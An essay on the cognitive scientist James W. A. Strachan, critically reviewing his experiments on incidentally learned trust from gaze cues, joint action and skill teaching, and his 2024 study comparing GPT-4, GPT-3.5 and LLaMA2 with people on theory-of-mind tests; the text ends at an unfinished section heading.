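# James W. A. Strachan: from experiments on human social cognition to testing language models

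## Training at York and the experiments on gaze and trust

James W. A. Strachan is an experimental cognitive scientist who studies how people learn about and from one another in social interaction. Most readers outside psychology know him as the first author of a 2024 study that gave people and large language models the same tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe, want, know or feel. For instance, theory of mind lets us predict that a friend will look for her keys where she left them if she does not know that someone has moved them. A large language model, such as GPT-4, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

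Strachan earned a BSc in Psychology in 2009, an MSc in Cognitive Neuroscience in 2013 and a PhD in Psychology in 2017, all at the University of York. He then held research posts at Central European University in Budapest, where he was working by 2017, and at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa. His interests widened to include joint action, in which two or more people coordinate their movements to reach a shared result. In 2023 he joined the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf on a Humboldt fellowship, and he later worked there on ASTOUND, an EU-funded project on artificial awareness and social competence in chatbots.

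Strachan's doctorate at York, under the psychologist Steven Tipper, examined how people come to distrust a stranger because of what the stranger does. His thesis, *Incidental learning of trust from identity-contingent gaze cues* (Strachan, 2016), explains why this is awkward to study. Many experiments on first impressions use photographs, so much of the judgement depends on the picture itself. One analysis of image properties accounted for 58% of the variation in people's impressions of unfamiliar faces. Other experiments give people a written description of someone's behaviour, which is closer to gossip than to meeting the person. Tipper and Andrew Bayliss had found a way around both problems in 2006, and Strachan built on it.

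### The gaze task

Gaze cueing is the shift of a viewer's attention towards where another person is looking. It happens quickly, is hard to suppress, and affects response times.

In Strachan's version, a trial begins with a cross in the centre of the screen for 600 milliseconds. A photographed face replaces it and looks straight ahead for a second and a half. Then the eyes move left or right. Half a second later a household object appears on one side, and the participant presses one key if it belongs in a kitchen and another if it belongs in a garage. The keys sit one above the other, so a glance to the left or right favours neither. People answer faster when the object appears where the eyes are looking.

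In the trust experiments, eight of the sixteen faces always look towards the place where an object is about to appear, and the other eight always look away from it. Participants are not told this, only that the faces are irrelevant and that they should ignore them. Across all sixteen faces, gaze direction does not predict where the object will be, so it is informative only to someone who connects it with a particular face. When Bayliss and Tipper later showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more trustworthy, people tended to pick the one that had always looked towards the object.

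A choice between two faces does not show whether the reliable one has gained trust or the misleading one has lost it. In *Incidental learning of trust*, Strachan, Kirkham and colleagues (2016) therefore asked people to rate every face before and after the gaze task by clicking on an unmarked line, which the computer scored from −100 to +100. Each face appeared ten times during the task. Half of the participants saw one set of eight faces behave reliably and half saw the other set do so, so the results could not be due to one set looking more honest.

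### What a misleading face loses

In the first experiment, which used neutral faces, 24 York students came to trust the misleading faces less, while their ratings of the reliable faces did not change. A second group of 24 saw the same people smiling and came to trust the reliable faces more. Their trust in the misleading faces fell, and this fall did not differ detectably from the first group's, but on its own it was not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.088). Strachan and colleagues attribute the gain in trust to the smile. I would put less weight on the gain than on the fall, because a later experiment, identical to the first, produced a different pattern for the reliable faces. Strachan seems to have taken the same view by the time of the thesis.

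The third experiment differed only in asking participants to rate how likeable each face was, rather than how trustworthy. The effect disappeared, even though the faces' gaze still shifted participants' attention about as much as before. A further experiment at Bangor University, with slightly smiling faces, also found no change in liking.

But people might simply think less of anything that slows them down. A misleading glance slows a participant by some tens of milliseconds, and earlier research had shown that people prefer things they can process easily. To test this, the team kept the delay but used faces that never moved their eyes. Participants alternated between two tasks, doing two trials of each at a time, and the first trial after every switch is reliably slower. Some faces always appeared on those slow trials and others always on the fast ones. Trust in the two sets did not diverge,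 whether participants had to judge the faces or saw them only in the background.

In the thesis, Strachan adds a third experiment of this kind and mentions five more that he did not report in full. The eight showed no consistent effect, which is decent evidence that slowness alone is not enough. This does not show that participants take an averted gaze for deception, as the papers often put it. A simpler explanation, which the 2016 paper also offers, is that the ratings reflect how reliable a face has been.

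### How long the distrust lasts

If the ratings reflected only a running tally kept during the task, they should fade once it ends. Strachan and Tipper tested this in *Examining the durability of incidentally learned trust from gaze cues* (2017), using four experiments with 30 people each. In the first, people rated the faces again without a delay. During the task, they took an average of 755 milliseconds to respond after a reliable glance and 800 after a misleading one. In the second, they watched videos of hands picking up objects for about five and a half minutes before rating the faces again. The third kept the videos but began with a matching task that showed the faces from several angles and with several expressions, so that people knew them better. The fourth kept the matching task and sent people out of the laboratory for an hour.

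In *Investigating the Formation and Consolidation of Incidentally Learned Trust*, Strachan, Guttesen and colleagues (2019) extended the delay to a week. Half of the 46 participants took a 90-minute nap after the gaze task, and the other half stayed awake. The table shows the difference in trust between reliable and misleading faces, minus any difference present at the start.

| Study | Delay before rating | People | Gap (points on a 200-point scale) |
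|---|---|---|---|
| Strachan and Tipper | None | 30 | 11 |
| Strachan and Tipper | About 5½ minutes | 30 | 6 (p = 0.067) |
| Strachan and Tipper | About 5½ minutes, familiar faces | 30 | 14 |
| Strachan and Tipper | One hour, familiar faces | 30 | 7 |
| Strachan and colleagues | None | 46 | 27 |
| Strachan and colleagues | 90 minutes | 46 (same people) | 21 |
| Strachan and colleagues | One week | 46 (same people) | 15 |

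The later study used smiling faces, more trials and a training stage in which people learned to pair each face with a sound, any of which may explain its larger gaps. In that study, the gaps clearly shrank over time but had not disappeared after a week.

The claim about familiarity is weaker. It rests on the difference between the second and third experiments of 2017, which had different participants. When Strachan and Tipper pooled all four experiments, they found no sign that the size of the effect varied between them. They took this as support for the effect's durability, but it does not support the idea that familiarity strengthened the effect. The pooled test also has a single degree of freedom, which suggests that they tested only for a steady trend from the first experiment to the fourth and could have missed the up-and-down pattern in the table.

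The nap made no detectable difference, and neither did replaying the sounds linked to some of the faces while people slept. The evidence that sleep has no effect is modest. Right after the nap, the data were 2.7 times more likely if sleep had no effect than if it had one. Strachan and colleagues suggest that people form a summary of each face during the task itself (roughly, "not to be trusted") and discard the individual episodes, which would leave little for sleep to strengthen.

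### Whether people know what they have learned

If that account is right, people should distrust a face without being able to say what it did. In a test reported in the 2019 paper, the experimenters told 30 people, straight after the gaze task, how the faces had behaved and asked them whether each of the sixteen had looked towards the objects or away. On average, people got 51% right. Four people reached 12 out of 16, the threshold for doing better than chance, and four others scored significantly below chance.

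Strachan and colleagues conclude that the learning is implicit, or outside awareness. The scoring makes this conclusion look firmer than it is. Participants could press a key to say that they did not remember, which they did on about 14% of trials. The analysis counted those responses as errors but still compared the total with 50%. If 51% of all responses were correct and 14% were "don't know", then close to 60% of the answers people gave were correct, which is poor but better than guessing. These 30 people also did not rate the faces for trust a second time, because the experimenters feared that one set of answers would influence the other. The test therefore cannot show that the same person distrusted the faces and lacked the memory.

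In the abstract of his thesis, Strachan describes the learning as happening outside conscious awareness. In their 2017 paper, he and Tipper say their data show only that it is incidental, meaning that people learn about something they have been told to ignore. "Incidental" seems the safer term, because several participants in the 2016 experiments could work out the purpose when prompted afterwards, though few did so with confidence.

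In an earlier study by Rogers, Bayliss, Tipper and colleagues, *I Want to Help You, But I Am Not Sure Why* (2013), 20 people did the gaze task and then invested between £1 and £10 with each face, as a measure of trust. Fifteen invested more with the reliable faces, though none of the 20 had noticed the pattern. But when asked to rate how much they trusted each face on a seven-point scale, they rated the reliable and unreliable faces alike. Such ratings did change in Strachan's experiments. His finer scale and before-and-after design may explain the difference, but ratings and investments may also measure somewhat different things.

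### How general the effect is

Group averages also hide differences between participants. In *The role of emotion in learning trustworthiness from eye-gaze*, Manssuer, Pawling and colleagues (2015) divided 50 participants into 27 whose ratings had shifted in the expected direction and 23 whose ratings had not. Gaze steered attention equally in both groups, but the groups differed in the activity of the facial muscles involved in smiling and frowning, which the team recorded during the task. Following someone's eyes therefore does not by itself produce a judgement about them. The same team found no comparable learning when arrows replaced faces, and took this to mean that the effect is specific to faces. However, they asked about liking in the arrow task, and Strachan's third experiment had found that liking does not change for faces either.

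The best estimate of the effect's size comes from the thesis. Strachan ran eighteen experiments and combined the eleven that measured trust before and after gaze cueing, with 357 people in total. The overall correlation was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.45), a moderate effect. Trust in misleading faces fell consistently, while ratings of reliable faces varied between experiments. The learning almost disappeared in one experiment, where Strachan assigned participants to a blue or a yellow team and showed the faces in matching shirts. Participants trusted their own team regardless of how each face behaved. All eleven experiments used the same experimenter and the same pool of participants at York, so the narrow interval is weak evidence about other populations.

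Barbato, Almulla and Marotta (2020), in *The Effect of Trust on Gaze-Mediated Attentional Orienting*, reviewed thirteen studies on trust and gaze cueing. They found consistent evidence that reliable gaze affects trust, though this calls for some caution because every study that the 2016 paper cites for the effect has Tipper as an author. The evidence was mixed on whether people follow the gaze of a trusted face more readily. The reviewers counted four studies that found stronger cueing from trustworthy faces and four that found no difference. One other study found stronger cueing from faces linked to bad behaviour, but only after taking into account how each participant judged that behaviour.

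Strachan's results are among those that show no difference. *Incidental learning of trust from eye-gaze* (Strachan, Kirkham and Manssuer, 2017) found that neither a face's race nor how trustworthy it first looked changed how strongly it directed attention, although trust shifted less for faces of another race than for faces of the participants' own. The York participants also showed no reliable sign of getting better at resisting misleading faces as the trials went on. Barbato and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain the conflict. Some experimenters created trust through gaze itself, others through facial features or short stories about a person's conduct, and the participants ranged from seven-month-old infants to adults of about seventy.

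## Joint action, imitation and teaching

Participants in the York experiments viewed photographs of faces alone, without interacting with a partner. At Central European University in Budapest, Strachan joined a department where Natalie Sebanz, Günther Knoblich and others were studying how two people act together. Since then, he has mostly studied how people coordinate with a partner and how skills pass from one person to another through movement.

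*Computing Joint Action Costs* (Török, Stanciu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates joint action with a family making paella. Everyone wants the same dish, but somebody has to chop the vegetables, and if one person picks an easy job, another may have to do a harder one.

### Sharing out the work

People doing a task together could each minimise their own effort, split the work evenly or minimise the total effort. Strachan and Georgina Török, then a doctoral student in Budapest, compared the last two options in *Efficiency is prioritised over fairness when distributing joint actions* (2020) and concluded that people favour minimising the total. Török's 2021 study, on which Strachan was not an author, tested the same two ideas and shows how such an experiment works.

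In that study, 120 people worked in pairs, facing each other across a large touchscreen laid flat on a table. Each person's side of the screen contained a circle and a square. On each trial, one person chose a shape and dragged it back to a starting point, and the partner then had to fetch the matching shape. For example, the chooser's square might be 25 centimetres away and the partner's 5, while both circles are 20 centimetres away. Choosing the circle would be easier for the chooser and split the work evenly, but choosing the square would reduce the pair's total distance from 40 centimetres to 30.

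Participants chose the option with the shorter total distance 77% of the time, compared with 66% expected by chance. They chose the more even split 47.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Each extra centimetre that a shape added to the chooser's distance, compared with the other shape, reduced the odds of choosing it by about 31%. An extra centimetre for the partner reduced them by about 25%, but the data do not clearly show that the two effects differ. In the earlier task in *Rationality in Joint Action* (Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2019), partners passed a single object along one path, so the chooser could have planned the whole route as if acting alone. The later study ruled this out by using separate areas.

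However, the fairness measure is calculated for one trial at a time. Partners took turns choosing over 200 trials, so uneven shares could balance out by the end. In *Co-efficiency*, a doctoral thesis, Török (2021) also reports that people gave more weight to their own effort than to their partner's when the two had to perform different kinds of action. Székely, Butterfill and Michael (2024) found in four experiments with 142 people that a preference for fairness affects how much effort people put into a joint task. The 2020 title is therefore too broad as a statement about cooperation in general.

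A more serious problem is that a shorter path saves time as well as effort. The chooser cannot start the next trial until the partner has finished, so a selfish person in a hurry would make the same choice as a considerate one. Török and colleagues even told participants to complete each trial as quickly as possible.

Azaad and Sebanz (2025), in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action*, separated time from effort by letting both partners drag objects at once, which doubles the effort but takes about as long as one person dragging alone. In their first experiment, 20 people chose between a goal that needed both partners and one that needed only one. They favoured the joint goal more when it was closer, and this preference was about as strong whether the joint goal required more or less dragging in total. In a later experiment, a tap sent the objects to either goal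 instantly, so distance no longer added time or effort, but it still influenced people's choices. When people tapped a separate button instead of the objects, the effect of distance was not significant, though the two versions did not differ reliably.

Azaad and Sebanz conclude that people use distance as a rule of thumb, and they doubt the interpretation of some studies, including the one by Strachan and Török. Azaad and Sebanz's results do not refute the finding that a partner's distance affects the choice, but they leave open whether people choose the shorter total distance to spare their partner or just to finish sooner.

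### Copying or reconstructing

Strachan's other main question in this period was what learners take from watching someone. Some researchers who study how culture changes over generations think learners copy what they see, and new variants arise from random mistakes. Others think learners work out what matters in the action and reconstruct it to suit their own situation. Under both accounts, a learner's version of a well-taught skill will look much like the teacher's, so similarity alone cannot show which is right.

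Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, looked for a case where copying and reconstruction would lead to different results. They describe a tennis coach who slows down a serve to make it easier to follow. A learner who copies will also serve slowly, while one who reconstructs will serve more like the coach would in a match.

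The experiment replaced the serve with a twelve-note melody on four drum pads. A musician played it as practice, then for an audience who would rate its style, and then for someone who would learn from the recording. Nobody told him how to change his playing. In the chosen performance, he exaggerated the contrast between long and short gaps between notes but kept roughly the same tempo. In the chosen demonstration, he lengthened the long gaps and slowed down overall.

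Thirty-two non-musicians watched the practice version twice. Half then learned from the performance and half from the demonstration, knowing what the musician had been trying to do. They took turns with the video until they had played the melody correctly ten times in a row. They only had to hit the right drums in the right order, so they could choose their own timing.

The team measured the gaps between taps in those last ten attempts and compared them with both videos the learner had seen. For tempo, they calculated how much the gaps differed in length. For rhythm, they checked whether the pattern of long and short gaps matched, after removing the similarity that any two versions of the melody would share. Timing closer to the video the learner had learned from counted as copying, and timing closer to the practice version counted as reconstruction.

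Strachan and colleagues report that learners copied the slow tempo of the demonstration, while in both groups the rhythm moved back towards the practice version. The tempo result is surprising because the team had thought learners might easily recognise slowness as a teaching device and ignore it.

The results count against the possibility that beginners simply play slowly whatever they watch. If they did, people who learned from the faster performance should have ended up further from their video than the others did from the demonstration, but their average distance was 674, compared with 716 for the others. Comparing the two groups' tempos directly would be a simpler check. The copying was also loose, since the demonstration itself was only 840 away from the practice version on the same measure.

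The rhythm result is less secure. It rests on the intercept of a statistical model, which is the predicted score for someone whose other measures are all zero. Those measures included scores on a test of musical perception, where a zero would be very strange. Researchers can avoid the problem by rescaling each measure so that zero means average, but Strachan and colleagues do not mention doing this. The intercept's standard error (0.26) is also nearly four times that of the difference between the groups (0.07), although one group's average should normally be more precise than the difference between two. If they did not rescale, the significant result (p = 0.038) applies to a learner who scored zero on every measure, not to a typical learner.

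The team also discusses a confound in the design. Learners had already seen the practice version, so they could have been copying it from memory. If so, those who needed more attempts, and so saw the second video more often, should have matched the practice version less closely. The team found no such trend, but 32 people is a small sample for ruling one out. The study used only one musician and one recording of each kind, so it is best taken as a proof of concept for a method, as Strachan and colleagues call it.

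### Teaching as coordination

The drum learners watched a recording, so the musician could not respond to their mistakes. In ordinary teaching, the teacher can respond. For example, a parent showing a child how to tie a shoelace will notice where the child fumbles and repeat that step more slowly.

In the theoretical paper *Flexible Cultural Learning Through Action Coordination* (2023), Mathieu Charbonneau, Arianna Curioni, Luke McEllin and Strachan argue that people can pass on technical skills in very different settings because teacher and learner continually adjust to each other, using the same mental abilities that let two people coordinate any joint action. They want researchers on cultural learning to borrow the methods of joint-action experiments, and researchers on joint action to pay more attention to learning and culture.

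Charbonneau and Strachan (2022), in *From Copying to Coordination*, had already criticised the usual approach, which treats learning as the transmission of information and measures success by how closely the learner's knowledge matches the teacher's. *Social Learning as Action Coordination*, an early draft by Strachan, Curioni and McEllin, distinguishes knowledge from information. Knowledge flows one way, from the skilled person to the unskilled one, but information usually flows both ways. For example, a child fumbling with shoelaces can't teach the parent how to tie them, but the fumbling helps the parent see what to do next.

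This is more a research proposal than a tested result. The drum study cannot support its central claim because it left out the mutual adjustment. A better test would compare learners whose teacher can see them with learners who watch a recording of the same teacher.

### Reading intentions from movement

If teachers adjust their movements for a learner, the adjustment should be measurable. In Hamburg, Strachan joined Cristina Becchio's group, which has developed ways to measure it. The group studies kinematics, or how a movement unfolds in space and time, including the speed and path of the wrist. He and Becchio had both worked earlier at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa.

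In *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023) used reaches for an object that the person meant either to pour from or to drink from. They described each reach as a set of numbers, and an "encoding model" estimated how well an ideal observer could infer the intention from those numbers. People watched the same reaches and guessed "pour" or "drink", and a "readout model" predicted each person's guesses from the same numbers. Comparing the two models shows whether viewers rely on the features that carry information about the intention. The study found that viewers picked up most of this information, but not all.

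The models have to be separate because a movement can reveal an intention that nobody notices. In the competitive game studied in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* (2026), a classifier identified which of three actions an opponent intended 47.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. The movements were equally revealing in the rounds that players won and lost, but players read them more successfully in the rounds they won.

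In his fellowship project, funded by the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, Strachan applied this approach to teaching. He asked whether the intention to teach changes a demonstration in recognisable ways. McEllin's doctoral thesis at Central European University had already given some reason to expect that it does. McEllin found that people move differently when they want to teach than when they want to coordinate, even if the action achieves the same practical result, and that observers could tell the two apart.

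Strachan and Becchio wanted to know how teachers decide what to emphasise when they have learned a skill on their own and have never seen anyone teach it. *Kinematic signatures of pedagogical communication*, a conference abstract, describes a study in which participants taught themselves a movement with an absolute and a relative timing target, the same distinction as in the drum study. They then demonstrated it for a new learner, emphasising one target or the other. Participants varied a lot in how well they had learned the relative timing, and their success correlated with particular features of their movements. Those who had learned it better changed those same features when demonstrating.

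Strachan and Becchio conclude that teachers recognise what mattered in their own learning and adjust it strategically. The abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes, and the pattern could also arise because people with better control of their movements are better at both learning the timing and exaggerating it. The results also do not show that learners benefit. In the terms of Becchio's group, they concern what a demonstration encodes, and another experiment would be needed to test what a student reads out.

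Testing a language model for theory of mind presents a similar difficulty, though this comparison is an interpretation, not a claim Strachan makes in these studies. Experimenters cannot observe a teacher's intention directly, so they have to infer it from movement, and the reliability of that inference depends on the comparison with movements made for another purpose. A model's correct answer about what a character believes is also only behaviour, and it might come from working out what the character knows or from having seen a similar story in training. As with the drummers, telling these apart requires a test in which they would lead to different answers.

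## How the Hamburg group came to test language models

Strachan moved from studying human movement to testing language models through ASTOUND, a project on machine consciousness. The project started in December 2022 with 3.3 million euros of EU money, according to *ASTOUND*, the project page of its funder, the European Innovation Council. *A new way to bring consciousness to AI*, the project's entry in the EU's research database, CORDIS, gives the goal as establishing consciousness in machines, beginning with a chatbot.

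The partners planned to build the chatbot on attention schema theory, which Michael Graziano of Princeton proposed. According to the theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and subjective awareness comes from this model. The brain also models other people's attention, which helps it predict what they will do. If so, a chatbot with an attention schema should be better at conversation, and the partners set out to test this.

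CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes how the partners divided the work in the first year. Graziano supplied the theory and worked with a company, Indeep AI, on fitting it to transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-4. The technical university in Madrid contributed experience in building chatbots and scoring dialogue automatically, and produced a set of conversations about artworks for training. The École Normale Supérieure in Paris worked on detecting the biases that chatbots pick up from their training text. The *Partners* page on ASTOUND's website also lists Guido Manzi's company, Alien Technology Transfer, for its expertise in AI.

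Becchio's group in Hamburg had the job of finding out how people respond to a chatbot with artificial consciousness compared with one without it. In the first year, the group gave theory of mind tests to existing language models and to many people, as groundwork for a planned "Turing-Graziano test" of consciousness. Such a test would need to measure more than theory of mind, since a system might predict what people believe without being aware of anything. The group made no claim about consciousness in the resulting study.

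The group also had a practical reason to start with existing models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT just before the project began, and nobody could show that an attention schema improved a chatbot's social skills without knowing how good chatbots already were. According to the European Innovation Council's page, the project changed course quickly when language models reshaped the field. Its prototypes, a tool for explaining complex documents and a guide for museum visitors, followed in December 2024 and May 2025.

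The tests were related to the group's movement research. Dalila Albergo's doctoral thesis, *Decoding Minds*, presents the language-model study alongside an experiment on how children with and without autism read intentions from reaching movements. Both studies are about what someone can infer about a mind from limited evidence. Stefano Panzeri, who supervised the thesis with Becchio, had helped develop the group's encoding and readout methods.

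Becchio told IEEE Spectrum that beforehand "we were all convinced that large language models would not pass these tests". She was recalling this on the day the results came out, and there were already reasons to expect a mixed result. In 2023, Michal Kosinski had argued that theory of mind may have emerged in language models, while Tomer Ullman had found that small changes to the test stories made the models fail.

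### The five tests

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 with people on five written tests:

- In the false belief test, one character hides an object and leaves, another character moves it, and the respondent says where the first will look on returning. In the control stories, the second character moves a different object.
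- In the irony test, a story ends with a remark that is either ironic or sincere, and the respondent says whether the speaker meant it.
- In the faux pas test, a speaker offends someone without knowing or remembering a key fact, and the respondent answers four questions about what happened.
- In the hinting test, the respondent explains an indirect request, such as "It's a bit hot in here" from someone who would like a window open. A correct answer gives both the meaning of the remark and the action the speaker wants.
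- In the strange stories test, the respondent explains why a character says or does something odd. For example, Simon is a known liar who says that a stolen ping-pong paddle is under his bed, so why will his brother look in the cupboard?

Four of these tests had been public for years, so their stories and answers could have been in a model's training data. The team therefore wrote new items with the same logic but different details: three for false belief, five for faux pas, six for hinting and four for strange stories. They wrote none for irony because the stories in that test were not publicly available.

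Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and each chat contained all the items of one test. The models kept no memory between chats, so Strachan and colleagues treated each chat as a new participant. But all 15 chats with GPT-4 sample one system, so they don't differ in the many ways that 50 people would. A small p-value therefore shows that GPT-4 behaved consistently on these stories, but it is little evidence about other models.

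Five experimenters scored the answers using the published criteria for each test, with some changes. Each scored one test in full and a fifth of another, and they agreed on over 95% of the items that two people had scored. In the hinting test, they dropped the follow-up question that people usually get after an incomplete answer, which made the test harder for everyone.

Only 250 of the 1,907 people took the five tests in the main comparison, with about 50 on each. Another 900 took part in a control study on faux pas, and 757 in one that used altered false belief stories. All were native English speakers aged 18 to 70, whom the team recruited online. The team excluded 13 others who had not answered the questions or seemed to have used a language model to answer them.

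LLaMA2 was a late addition to the study. *Testing Theory of Mind in GPT Models and Humans*, a version Strachan had presented at a conference, covered only OpenAI's models, as did the manuscript he first sent to Nature Human Behaviour. In the October 2023 comments in the journal's *Peer Review Information*, one reviewer objected that nobody could repeat the experiment exactly because OpenAI kept its models private and kept changing them. The reviewer suggested adding an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

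The team then tested three sizes of LLaMA2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* mistakenly gives these figures as the number of "tokens", or pieces of text, in the training sets, though its supplement correctly gives them as parameter counts. The main results cover only the largest model, because the smaller two too often gave answers that the team could not score.

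The researchers gave the five tests to the GPT models in April 2023, to people in June and July, and to LLaMA2 in October and November. The paper came out in May 2024, but its results describe models from 2023, which are now several generations old.

### How the models scored

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's typical score and the human one. The paper labels these figures Z, the usual name for a test statistic, but they are far too small to produce the effect sizes printed beside them, and they make sense as differences in score.

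| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Both near perfect | Both near perfect | Both near perfect |
| Irony | 0 (p = 0.040) | −17 | −42 |
| Hinting | 0 (p = 0.040) | 0 (not significant) | −20 |
| Strange stories | +13 | −6 (not significant) | −13 |
| Faux pas | −40 | −80 | +10 |

GPT-4 scored significantly higher than people on the irony and hinting tests, but the typical difference rounds to zero, so its advantage there means very little. Its lead on the strange stories test is larger. That test gives more points for fuller explanations, though, and people could answer in as few as two characters, so some of the gap may come from how much they chose to write.

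The perfect false belief scores are the hardest to interpret. In both the standard and control stories, the right answer is the place where the character left the object. A model could therefore pass by always naming the first hiding place, without tracking anyone's beliefs.

The new items partly guard against memorised answers. Only GPT-3.5 did reliably worse on them, and only on faux pas, where its score on the old items was already close to zero. LLaMA2 did better on the new hints than on the old ones, as people did. But Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that this check is weak for false belief and faux pas, because a shortcut that works on the old stories will also work on new ones with the same structure.

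The novel items also always came after the published ones in the same chat, so a model might have learned the format from the earlier items. This is less of a concern because the team found no sign that GPT-4 or LLaMA2 improved over the course of the published items.

### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

The faux pas results were odd. GPT-4 did not do well on this test, although it did well on all the others, and LLaMA2, the weakest model on three of the other tests, scored higher than people.

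In one of the stories, Jill has just bought new curtains and put them up. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. After three other questions, the respondent has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The team counted only "no" as correct.

GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but it answered that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew. Most of the errors by both GPT models were like this. Only 2 of 349 responses said that the speaker did know. (The 349 are probably the wrong answers, since the two models gave 450 in total.)

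This answer is understandable. The paper's first draft illustrated the test with a story about an apple pie, and one reviewer's intuition about it matched the model's. The team then found that only 78% of people had given the expected answer to that story, so they replaced it in the text with the curtains story, for which 92% had. Still, people committed to an answer far more often than GPT-4 did, and they almost never gave non-committal answers like GPT-4's.

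Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Failure of inference: the model cannot work out what Lisa knew, because doing so depends on things the story leaves out, such as the social rule against insulting a friend's new curtains.
- Buridan's ass: the model can suggest that Lisa did not know, but ranks this no higher than the alternatives. The name comes from the donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay.
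- Hyperconservatism: the model can identify Lisa's ignorance as the likeliest explanation, but will not commit to it.

To separate them, the team ran the faux pas likelihood test, which used the same stories but asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know. A model that could not make the inference should still fail, and one that could not choose between the explanations should call them equally likely. A hyperconservative model should now answer correctly, because the question no longer requires certainty.

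GPT-4 answered every item correctly without further prompting. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, but it needed a follow-up question on about 3% of items and missed the faux pas on about 9%. Strachan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models could make the inference but had been too cautious to commit to it.

The result fits hyperconservatism best of the three, but it doesn't show when the model makes the inference. GPT-4 might have identified the most likely explanation when asked the original question but not stated it, or it might have compared the explanations only because the new question required it. The team also rescored the original answers, accepting any that mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a possibility, and the scores barely rose. So the original answers contain little sign that GPT-4 had made the inference and withheld it.

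In the hospital's press release, *Neues aus der Forschung* (Universitätsklinikum Hamburg-Eppendorf, 2024), Strachan leans towards the second possibility. He says that GPT models are technically able to draw social conclusions but do so less spontaneously, because the conclusions seem too uncertain to them.

The paper suggests that the caution may come from the training OpenAI used to stop its models making things up. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the team had no access to a version of GPT-4 without that training for comparison.

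### Checking for a bias towards ignorance

Every story contained a faux pas, so the right answer to the reworded question was always that the speaker more likely did not know. A model that always gave this answer would get full marks without using the story. A bias towards this answer could also explain LLaMA2's high score on the original test.

The team therefore designed the belief likelihood test, which has six new stories, each in three versions. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school and has since become confident. At a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class. In the faux pas version, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he isn't coming. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the knowledge-implied version, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry.

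Compared with the neutral version, someone who follows the story should say "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version and "knew" more often for the knowledge-implied version. Each person answered one item, and each model answered every item 15 times in separate chats, which gave 90 answers per version.

The answers of people, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all shifted in both directions. This is the best evidence in the study that the GPT models were using information in the stories. It is slightly weaker evidence about why GPT-4 failed earlier, because the team ran this test about six months after the original and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

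GPT-4's answers were also more cautious than people's, even when the question was only about likelihood. GPT-4 said it could not tell in 42 of 90 answers to the neutral version (47%), compared with 28 of 303 for people (9%). For the knowledge-implied version, it said this in 17 of 90 answers, while none of the 298 human answers expressed uncertainty. GPT-3.5 never said it could not tell for any version, so hyperconservatism describes GPT-4 better than GPT models in general.

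LLaMA2 gave the answer "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, so the stories had some effect on its answers. But its answers to the neutral and knowledge-implied versions did not differ detectably. It was not reliably more likely to answer that Amanda knew who Michael was when the story included a question to him about his poetry.

On its own, this is fairly weak evidence of a bias, since the data were only about 1.8 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. The answers to another question are stronger evidence. The team also asked whether anyone in the story had said something they should not have said, and the table shows how often the answer was yes.

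| Version | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral | 19% | 15% | 71% | 100% |
| Knowledge implied | 30% | 28% | 88% | 100% |

LLaMA2 answered yes every time, even when Amanda had only asked where the bar was. A model that reports an offence in every story will score well on a test in which every story contains one. The abstract calls LLaMA2's superiority on faux pas "illusory", which is probably right, but the team did not run the three-version test on the original stories, so it cannot tell how much of the original score came from the bias.

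## What Strachan concludes, and the objections

Strachan calls the GPT models' performance impressive. In May 2024 he told El País, for the article *Study concludes that ChatGPT responds as if it understands the emotions*, that the models' ability to draw conclusions about beliefs and intentions must come from statistical relationships in the language they learn from. But he said the tests reveal nothing about "the nature or even the existence of cognition-like processes in machines".

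He explained why in June, in an interview for Eric Dolan's *Stunning AI discovery* (2024). Psychologists designed these tests for people, so they could assume that whoever answers has a mind and measure how well it works, but nobody can assume this about a language model. Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded the Spanish National Research Council's AI institute, similarly told El País that a program can score well on a reading comprehension test without understanding what it reads.

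Strachan's remark about statistics does not settle whether a model memorises answers or learns a general way of working out what characters know, because it would learn either one from patterns in text. He drew a more interesting conclusion in the June interview: if a model can solve these tests after training on text, then much of how people reason about each other must be present in language and partly recoverable from it. This conclusion requires that the models did more than memorise the answers, but not that they have minds.

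Strachan does not appear to have made any public statement on AI risk or governance.

### A claim the team dropped

Strachan and colleagues had earlier made a stronger claim. Their conference abstract from early 2024 said that GPT's lack of a body in an environment where it can act makes its capacity "qualitatively different from human cognition". This claim concerns what produces GPT's answers, which Strachan later said the tests could not address. The study also did not compare systems with and without bodies. By June, he was saying that the models did surprisingly well without bodily experience.

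The claim seems to have been dropped because a reviewer objected, in the peer-review file published by Nature Human Behaviour, that the last sentence of the submitted abstract seemed "more like a belief" than a finding. The team agreed to change it. The file does not include that abstract, but the conference version, which has the same title as the submission, ends with the claim about bodies, so this was probably the sentence. The same reviewer wanted the team to say that they had conclusively demonstrated human-level theory of mind in GPT-4. In the published paper, the team says only that the models' behaviour is consistent with the results of such reasoning in people.

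### The second reviewer's case

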